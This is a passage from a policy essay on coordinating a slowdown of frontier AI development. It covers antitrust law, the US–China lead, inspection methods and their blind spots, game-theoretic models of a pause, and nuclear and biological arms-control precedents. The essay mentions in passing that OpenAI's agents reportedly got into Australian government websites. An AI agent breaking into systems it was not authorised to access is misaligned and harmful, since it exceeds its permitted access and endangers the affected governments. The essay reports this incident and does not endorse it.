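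The companies can check fairly easily whether the law really prevents them from agreeing to slow down. They can send the Department of Justice a proposed agreement and ask for a business review letter. The department will say that it intends to sue, that it doesn't, or that it won't state its intentions. In 2020 the federal antitrust agencies aimed to answer such requests about the pandemic within seven days. Felstead suggests that AI labs had not requested a letter by 2025 because a refusal to answer would leave them even more uncertain.

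A favourable letter from the Justice Department would not stop customers from suing. The companies would need Congress or the president for protection against such claims. The president can arrange voluntary agreements for national defence under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. But a request for a letter would show what the companies were willing to sign if it named the participants, the length of the pause and the inspectors. If the department then threatened to sue, the companies would have a much better excuse for not slowing down together.

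## Whether the United States and China could slow down together

Even if the US government let American companies agree on a slower pace, the agreement would not bind Chinese developers. Much of the case against slowing down alone depends on the assumption that China would not stop, or that nobody could check whether it had.

### The length of the American lead

In September, Amodei argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, as Bauschard recounts in *The Race to What?* (2026). If they slowed by more, China could pull ahead. Amodei thinks this would pose "grave danger", because Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and might let China dominate democracies militarily even if nothing went wrong. In an earlier interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk,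 he said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down.

Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate of about 7 months. The usual way to measure the lead is to score both countries' models on the same benchmarks and count the months between an American model reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it.

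This method covers only models that outsiders can test. American companies keep some of their strongest models internal, so their real lead may be longer, though Chinese developers may have unreleased models too. If American companies hold back releases for safety, the measured lead will shrink even though the real one hasn't. A Chinese developer can also match an American model's score without matching its underlying ability, by tuning its own model to do well on benchmarks or training it on the American model's answers.

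If 7 months is right, the lead is about five times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay. It would also be longer than the 126 days by which Gould and Bostock estimate a 60-day waiting period would postpone superintelligence, but shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain for alignment research. By his own rule, he can't have that much time unless China slows down too or the lead grows. Lifland similarly objects that the November essay seems to imply that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small.

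Bauschard objects that Amodei never explains what it means to lead. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots or uses AI in more factories. He argues that what matters is a specific gap, such as one side being able to launch a cyberattack that the other can't detect or recover from. If he is right, slowing by 8 months with a 7-month lead might do no harm. I find this less reassuring if AI is speeding up its own development, because the other country's one-month lead could then grow quickly.

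### Spending the lead, with and without chip controls

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* also shows how much difference controls might make. In the paper, a follower that starts six months behind and mostly copies needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that pauses for safety research.

| Change to the follower | Longest pause before it overtakes | Risk of catastrophe with that pause |
|---|---|---|
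| None | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Its research capacity grows half as fast | 13.4 months | 24% |
| Its own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
| It copies half as fast | 15.2 months | 18% |

The two middle rows represent export controls on chips, and the last represents better security at American companies. The risks again assume that the danger ends once either country finishes. In this example, chip controls lengthen the pause by only about six weeks. Security appears twice as effective, but the change in its row is larger. Gan calculates that a 10% cut in copying and a 10% cut in the follower's own research would each add about 0.6 months. However, a company can improve its security without waiting for Congress or Beijing, and if it doesn't, a thief could quickly erase the lead.

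*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) bases its case for slowing on computing power. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a leading Chinese one. Since research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, he thinks 3.5 times the power might make research 1.9 times as fast.

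Suppose the Chinese lab has 1 unit of computing power, all of it for research, and the American lab has 3.5. The American lab can match the Chinese lab's research speed with 1 unit, or 29% of its total. If it uses 2 units, its research is about 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese lab's, and it still has 43% left for safety work and customers. If export controls failed and the Chinese lab's computing power doubled, the American lab would need 57% of its own to match the Chinese lab's research speed.

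This supports a long slowdown better than the 7-month figure does, because the American lab could keep its lead for as long as it kept its advantage in chips. But the calculation omits copying, which lets a follower advance faster than its own research would allow. Parrack also thinks pacing might not slow the United States at all, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

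Roussel and colleagues find that countries are most tempted to race when they are almost level, so a leader that slowed until its rival caught up could bring about the kind of race it most wanted to avoid. Widening the lead is also risky. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

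### What inspectors could check and what they would miss

If a slowdown lasted longer than one country's lead over the other, each would want proof that the other was slowing too. Proposals for a joint slowdown agreement usually combine several kinds of inspection.

| Method | What it would show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Whether a country has declared all the AI chips that it made or bought | Smuggled chips and output from secret factories |
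| Inspecting data centres | How many chips are installed and how much power they use | Hidden sites, and what the chips are computing |
| Monitoring large training runs | How much computing power goes into each new model | Better algorithms and data, and big runs disguised as several small ones |
| Embedded evaluators | What staff are working on and whether they follow the rules | A secret project in another building or organisation |

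Chip counts don't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose a country has a million AI chips, and a forbidden training run needs 100,000 of them for three months. If inspectors can account for 95% of the chips, the missing 50,000 could finish the run in six months. If they can account for 99%, the missing 10,000 would take two and a half years. A small improvement in the count can therefore give the other country much more time to notice the run.

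Limits on training runs are easier to evade without breaking any rule. Finke points out that AI would continue to improve under a cap on computing power, because developers would find better algorithms and training data. An agreement that relied on a cap would have to lower it over time, so the two countries would have to keep renegotiating.

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any commitment to pace AI verifiable. They could spot a change of algorithm that counting chips would not reveal. But an evaluator who knows enough to confirm that Anthropic has slowed down also knows a lot about how Anthropic builds its models, and it seems unlikely that the United States or China would give the other's inspectors that kind of access. Neutral inspectors would help if both governments trusted them. Otherwise, inspection could speed up copying and shorten the lead that made the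 United States willing to sign.

Some researchers have proposed locks on AI chips, with each country holding a key that can halt the other's development. These locks would replace much of the inspection with direct control. Finke hopes for something like them but assumes that signatories won't have them and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

### Why time works against a pause

Suppose both countries stop improving their AI but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months but that research capacity doubles only every year, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. A secret project that would take six months at the start of the pause would take about 3.3 months if it began a year later and 1.7 months if it began two years later, while the visible gap between the countries stayed the same.

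In Gan's main example, the follower can still copy, so at the start of the pause it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier. The leader wants to discover any secret project by the follower before the follower catches up, and restart its own programme. The follower gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if the leader catches it in time and both race. With these numbers, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating. But the follower needs less time to catch up as the pause goes on, so inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance at 32%.

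| Months since the pause began | Follower's time to reach the frontier in secret | Average time to detection needed to deter it | Would both countries pay for this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | No |
| 48 | 2.0 months | 5 months | No |

The last row extends Gan's equations beyond the dates in the paper. Faster detection costs more, and in this example neither country gains enough from the pause to justify paying for an average detection time below 18 months. The agreement therefore stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, even if neither country cheats.

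If the leader needs two months to restart after it discovers the cheating, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to 31.8 months. A verified promise that the follower will do as much safety research as the leader extends it to 25.5 months, because it makes the pause more valuable to both countries.

Inspections good enough to deter a follower from cheating would still let it succeed 68% of the time if it cheated anyway. To reduce this to 10%, inspectors would have to find a secret project within about five months on average, even at the start, which is far faster than either country in the example would pay for.

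Gan's results depend heavily on the values he gives to survival and control, and he acknowledges that no evidence guides those values, so these dates aren't forecasts. In the scenario he takes from the AI Futures Project, a race would carry an 80% chance of catastrophe, and the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart the race and probably kill everyone. The threat to restart isn't believable until safety research has made racing less deadly, so the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

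He also assumes that overtaking the frozen frontier amounts to winning. In his own simulation, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. The follower gains only if it can do something decisive with its temporary lead.

The general point still holds despite these problems, because a secret project gets quicker as long as chips accumulate. The obvious remedy is to stop accumulating them. If research capacity stayed constant during the pause, so would the time the follower needs. This would also answer Hassabis's objection that better chips would make the race worse after a long moratorium. But the agreement would be much more expensive, since customers use the same chips.

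### Plan A and how a pause would end

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and large training runs would take place only in audited clusters.

A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9-month pause in Gan's example. By the end of the fourth year, inspectors would have about two months to find a secret project and respond. Plan A would therefore need either much cheaper inspection than Gan assumes or a limit on chips. Six years of preparation might make both possible, which is a good reason to start preparing long before a pause.

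Restarting could also be dangerous. At Gan's assumed rate of growth, five years would multiply computing power by about 1,000 and research capacity by 32. If both countries lifted every restriction on the same day in 2040, AI would suddenly improve far faster than before the pause.

Finke studied how to avoid an ending like this. He looked at eight earlier treaty regimes, mostly on weapons and the environment, and found that none specified the conditions under which the whole agreement would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mainly covered what happens when one country wants to leave early. This gap matters more for AI than for biological weapons because most supporters of an AI pause want development to resume eventually, while hardly anyone wants to resume making biological weapons.

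Finke considers several ways to decide when to relax the limits. A fixed date is easy to verify but might arrive before AI is safe, and developers could spend the last months preparing to speed up as soon as the limits end. A council of experts could judge the danger, but governments may not want to give it so much power. He recommends a combination, in which the countries agree on a fixed period and set up a new organisation to work out the conditions for going further during that time. He would then raise the limit on computing power in steps.

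Countries could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long, so signatories would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. But in Gan's example, once the pause had lasted about 33 months, a follower could secretly reach the frontier in under four months. It could announce its withdrawal, start immediately and catch up before the others could restart. The agreement should therefore let the others restart before the notice period ends if they find evidence of cheating.

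An agreed way to end a pause might also make it more acceptable to someone like Amodei, who objects partly because of the benefits AI would bring. Those benefits are a stronger reason to oppose a ban than to oppose a pause with a date for its first review.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

Official talks between the United States and China about AI risk are recent and rare. The Biden administration held one round with China in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits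 that summit with making the two countries' dealings over AI more pragmatic.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both countries to discuss their fear of losing control of AI and to begin talking explicitly about the pace of its development. It did not expect a treaty but thought it would be "far more foolish" not to try to use the opportunity.

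Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to a continuing dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and to a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and don't mention slowing down. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the countries would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

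The incident channel could still be useful. Parrack notes that OpenAI's agents got into Australian government websites over the summer. If a similar group of agents broke into a Chinese ministry's systems, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was an accident and not an attack. Officials who use the channel might also learn how much they can trust each other, though it wouldn't show whether either country had slowed down.

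Trump has been much less worried than the company leaders. Two days after Amodei's September essay, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His condition for guardrails is much like Amodei's for slowing down.

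Chinese leaders seem to have said very little directly about slowing AI. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi took a more measured tone than Trump at the September summit and said that AI must develop under human control. At Davos in January 2025, the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody can confidently accelerate without working brakes. Both remarks are compatible with a slowdown, but also with rapid development once safeguards seem adequate.

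No leading Chinese developer seems to have made a conditional offer like those of Hassabis or Anthropic. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion, according to Roussel and colleagues. That suggests Alibaba intends to race, though Google planned to spend over three times as much in 2026 alone.

Chinese executives have complained mostly about chips. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. A company already short of chips may see a proposal to slow down as a request to fall further behind.

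There is suspicion on both sides. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that the slowdown Anthropic proposes would benefit Beijing.

### Infeasible or barely tried

People who think coordination is infeasible can point to real obstacles: both governments see AI as a source of military power, a secret project would be hard to find, and neither country trusts the other's promises. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That warning is an argument against stopping alone and offers little evidence about whether China would join.

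The United States and China have held a handful of talks, but neither government seems to have offered the other a specific limit on AI development, so Beijing has probably had no such offer to reject. An AFP article in the Deccan Chronicle, *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), lists the US government's own reluctance among the obstacles, alongside competition and geopolitics. Preparing for a pause would be easier than pausing, and IFP, another Washington think tank, recommends that the two countries use their dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways of verifying them.

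None of this shows that China would agree to slow down, and its decision may depend more on the terms than on the principle. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he has presented pacing as a way to preserve the American lead. Anthropic argued in an earlier essay that democracies "must lead" and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that Beijing will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress if it refuses a deal.

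Gan's model supports the first half of their argument. If the leader expects to win 60% of the control in a race instead of 50%, the follower has less to gain from a pause, and the agreement lasts 2.9 months instead of 18.9. The United States could change this with a threat that makes a race less attractive to China, or with a more generous offer, such as the chips China's developers say they lack. But selling more chips would shorten the lead that protects the United States if the deal fails, so Amodei has a reasonable motive for refusing even if he wants an agreement.

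Leaders who call a joint slowdown infeasible may help make it infeasible. In the assurance game between A and B, each side slows only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 70% chance that the United States would keep to an agreement. They then hear the head of a leading American company call a pause "infeasible" and lower their estimate to 60%. That is below the threshold, so they should race, and Americans would conclude from this that China was never going to stop.

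I doubt that Amodei's essays have moved Chinese opinion this much. Officials in Beijing presumably pay more attention to export controls and to Trump. Amodei has also supported talks and applauded the incident channel. His words probably matter more in Washington, where the claim that China won't stop is a convenient reason to do nothing. A politician who opposes limits on American companies can quote him saying the argument is correct, without finding out whether China would accept the same limits.

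A small offer would test whether the two countries could slow down together better than another prediction would. The United States could propose that one leading developer in each country wait 60 days before using its next model for AI research, with inspectors at a few named data centres. The American company would risk about two months of a seven-month lead. If China refused, there would be much better evidence for Amodei's pessimism.

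## Earlier cases of stopping first: nuclear tests, biological weapons and gene splicing

Governments have made offers like this to rivals before, and have sometimes stopped before getting an answer. The United States and the Soviet Union each did this with nuclear weapons during the Cold War. One of these moves got an answer in eight days, but another went 19 months without the response the first mover wanted. In 1974 a group of biologists stopped some of their experiments and asked everyone else to do the same.

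### Nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961

At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting nuclear tests. People around the world feared radioactive fallout, so the announcement put Washington under great political pressure, according to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. But the Soviet Union gave up little at first. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, complained that the halt came just after a Soviet test series "of unprecedented intensity". He also objected that the Soviet Union had left itself free to test again if the United States carried out a series it had already announced. The United States went ahead with that series, and the Soviet Union resumed testing after six months.

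The halt did lead to talks, though. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would begin, if the Soviet Union and Britain stopped too.

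Unlike the AI leaders' conditional statements, the moratorium had a start date, so no country had to wait for another to stop first. But the date also led all three countries to rush through tests in September and October, and the Soviet Union continued into November. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said the November tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off "for the time being." The Soviet Union then stopped. If Eisenhower had applied his condition strictly, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

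The moratorium on nuclear tests lasted almost three years without a treaty. It weakened at the end of 1959, when Eisenhower let the American commitment expire and promised only to give notice before testing. The countries kept negotiating but could not agree on inspections. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". An AI developer might likewise refuse inspections because it is further behind than its rivals think, rather than because it is cheating.

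The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, and Kennedy ordered underground tests four days later. In the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), American intelligence analysts gave two main reasons for the Soviet decision: the military wanted tests, especially for missile defence, and Soviet leaders wanted to look tough during a crisis over Berlin.

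The Soviet Union announced that it was resuming tests, so better detection of explosions would not have saved the moratorium. But the analysts thought it had been preparing its test sites for many months, so inspectors at those sites might have given the Americans some warning. The equivalent for AI would be watching for preparations for forbidden training runs as well as for the runs themselves.

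The two countries then tested more than 200 weapons in the 16 months to the end of 1962. From 1953 to 1958, they and Britain had carried out 231 atmospheric tests, or about 3.2 a month. At that pace, the moratorium prevented about 110 tests, but the countries carried out about 150 more than expected after it ended. This comparison is rough, and the moratorium probably prevented more than 110 tests because testing had been speeding up beforehand. Even so, the countries later made up for many of the missed tests.

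### Kennedy's pledge of June 1963

In his *American University Commencement* address on 10 June 1963, Kennedy declared that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so" and added, "We will not be the first to resume."

Kennedy's promise was also conditional, but he promised not to resume nuclear testing until another country did, whereas most AI leaders would stop only after their rivals had stopped. If two countries both made Kennedy's promise, neither would test.

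Khrushchev called Kennedy's June 1963 speech at American University the best by any American president since Roosevelt. Eight weeks after it, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. The speech was only partly responsible for the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments the previous autumn, and they had been negotiating a test ban for years.

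Kennedy also gave up little with his pledge. Both countries had just finished many atmospheric tests, and they could still test underground. They could detect atmospheric explosions from a distance, so they no longer had to agree on inspectors. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but Burr and Montford think it helped the superpowers develop weapons because it made underground testing routine. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years.

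The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a strategy much like Kennedy's, in which one side takes a small conciliatory step and then a larger one if its rival responds. Russia Matters quotes his hope to "run the arms race in reverse". According to the Belfer Center, the superpowers went on to make reciprocal cuts in defence budgets, troops in Central Europe and production of bomb material. Anthropic could try something similar by promising to extend its 14-day wait to 30 days if OpenAI or Google adopted a wait of its own.

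### Gorbachev's unanswered moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, stopped all his country's nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to join him. He renewed the moratorium several times and kept to it until February 1987. The United States tested more than 20 weapons in those 19 months (Bidgood and Revill, 2026, *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*). Gorbachev had to go on television to reassure Soviet citizens who thought the halt was putting them at risk.

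President Reagan's officials had several reasons for refusing to join the moratorium. Some remembered 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again". Gorbachev had told Reagan about the moratorium only a day before announcing it, which made it look like propaganda. The officials also noticed that the Soviet Union had nearly finished modernising its weapons, while the United States was only partway through. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a joint halt would stop America from catching up.

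To address the worry about cheating, Gorbachev offered in December 1985 to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union if the United States joined the halt, as Time reported. The administration still refused. When Gorbachev extended the moratorium in August 1986, a State Department spokesman said that a moratorium was "not in our security interests", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. Reagan's officials did care about verification, but the offer of inspections was not enough because they wanted to keep testing.

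Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium still did some good by helping to revive talks on testing. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union carried out a joint experiment in measuring each other's explosions, and in 1990 they ratified two older treaties limiting the size of tests. These were modest results for 19 months without testing, but the Soviet Union does not seem to have suffered much from the pause.

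### The arms cuts of autumn 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove similar weapons from ships and cancel several missile programmes. He would do this whether or not the Soviet Union responded, though he asked it to take similar steps. By the end of the next day, for the first time in over 30 years, no American bombers were on nuclear alert, according to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012).

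Gorbachev responded on 5 October with a similar list of cuts. The pledges were not legally binding, and neither country could verify that the other was keeping them. The American stockpile nevertheless fell by half between 1990 and 1994.

Both leaders had good reasons to make these cuts anyway. A failed coup in Moscow that August had raised fears about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. Sokov and Potter write in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow was worried too, especially about short-range weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Bush faced a large budget deficit, and his national security adviser privately called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program". A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's cuts would save 11 billion roubles.

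Bush's move probably still made a difference. Many senior Soviet officials doubted his sincerity, and Gorbachev's advisers had to win them over. Persuading them to cut first would have been harder. Bush had also taken more care than Gorbachev did in 1985. He sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before going on television.

Gorbachev's list included another one-year halt to nuclear testing. A similar offer had failed six years earlier, when the United States was still developing a new generation of weapons. This time Congress responded with its own moratorium, which became law in October 1992, and the United States has kept to it ever since.

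### Nixon and biological weapons

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without first asking the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States had a research laboratory, a test site and a factory for these weapons. But Nixon's science advisers had told him that they were slow, unreliable and of little use on the battlefield, and the United States already had a large nuclear arsenal. He kept his chemical weapons, which his officials considered more useful. The officials also feared that poorer countries would acquire biological weapons, and that the American program would show them how.

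The diplomatic response was very favorable, and by August 1970 American diplomats saw signs that the Soviet Union might accept a separate ban on biological weapons. Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It bans the development and possession of these weapons but has no inspection system.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that developed biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

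The United States tried to show that it had ended its biological weapons program by destroying its stocks publicly and letting the Soviet health minister visit a converted facility. A Russian scholar whom Bidgood and Revill quote thinks the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever they did. Openness by the side that stops first is therefore not always enough to reassure its rival, and it does not show what the rival is doing.

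Nixon's decision was probably still a good one. The United States gave up weapons it hardly wanted and could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. An AI developer that stopped training while a rival secretly continued would have no such substitute.

### The biologists' moratorium of 1974

Recombinant DNA, or gene splicing, means joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974, 11 American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter that asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of gene-splicing experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. Berg had already shelved an experiment of the second kind.

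The scientists did not make their restraint depend on anyone else's. They wanted to wait until researchers understood the dangers better or could contain them. Other laboratories seem to have complied, although no government had told them to. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the research it funded.

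The moratorium lasted only about seven months and covered a small part of the field, so it did little harm to anyone's career. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique, so the letter was hard to dismiss as an attempt by laggards to catch up. Laboratories also depended on a few funders and journals that could penalize anyone who ignored the moratorium.

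### Why some first moves got a response

| First move | Condition | What the first mover gave up | Response | How long the restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, March 1958 | Others stop too | Little at first | More tests, then an offer to stop together | Six months |
| Eisenhower's offer, August 1958 | Others stop from 31 October | Development of new weapons | All three countries stopped by early November | Almost three years |
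| Nixon, 1969 | None | Weapons of doubtful use | A treaty, then secret Soviet cheating | Ever since, in the United States |
| Biologists, 1974 | Until the risks were clearer | A few months of some experiments | Wide compliance | Seven months, then safety rules |
| Kennedy, June 1963 | Nobody else tests in the atmosphere | Little, as underground tests continued | A treaty within eight weeks | Ever since |
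| Gorbachev, August 1985 | Renewed repeatedly while asking America to join | Development of new weapons | Refusal and more than 20 American tests | 19 months |
| Bush, September 1991 | None | Weapons he mostly no longer wanted | Soviet cuts within eight days | Lasting cuts, but unverified |

Whether a rival follows suit seems to depend most on how much it would lose by doing so. Reagan refused to join a halt that would have interrupted his weapons programme, whereas Gorbachev in 1991 could save money by copying Bush. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023) similarly finds that nuclear cooperation works better when neither side thinks it will gain an advantage over the other.

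Bidgood and Revill advise governments to make first moves that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, because these are more convincing. This is sensible, but the moves that got the best responses in these cases mostly required little sacrifice. Bush and Nixon gave up things they had largely stopped wanting, and their rivals could do the same or pretend to. If AI companies behave similarly, they will readily match each other's restraint where it hardly slows them down.

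Verification matters more for whether an agreement holds than for whether a rival responds in the first place. Gorbachev offered inspections and was refused, while Bush got a response without them. The ban on atmospheric tests, which are easy to detect, has held between its original parties, but the Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons for years.

McDonnell recommends keeping the number of countries small, and only two or three had to agree in the nuclear cases. France and China stayed outside the test ban, but they were too far behind to deter the superpowers from agreeing to it. This suggests that leading AI companies might be able to slow down without including everyone, as long as those left out are well behind. The biologists succeeded with far more participants, though they asked for much less.

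The table covers only seven cases, and they are famous partly because most of them had some effect. Historians pay less attention to offers that everyone ignored, so first moves probably fail more often than they do in the table.

### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

Governments do not earn revenue from nuclear tests, and Bush and Gorbachev both saved money by cutting weapons. A company that stops improving its models may lose customers while still paying for its data centres. Old weapons also keep their value much longer than old AI models, since few customers would pay much for a three-year-old chatbot. After almost three years without tests, American and Soviet bombs could still destroy cities, so neither country had lost its main protection.

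A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is also much easier to detect than a training run. Presidents can sign treaties with their rivals, while American companies might break the law by agreeing with each other to slow down.

In one respect the companies have an easier problem than Kennedy and Khrushchev did, because they can ask Congress for a law that binds all their American rivals. No higher authority could have imposed a test ban on both the United States and the Soviet Union.

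The biologists are the closest match, since they were private researchers who competed to be first. But there was no gene-splicing industry in July 1974. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique that November, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing a Harvard group to copy the insulin gene, used a type of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe. They said they later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved type.
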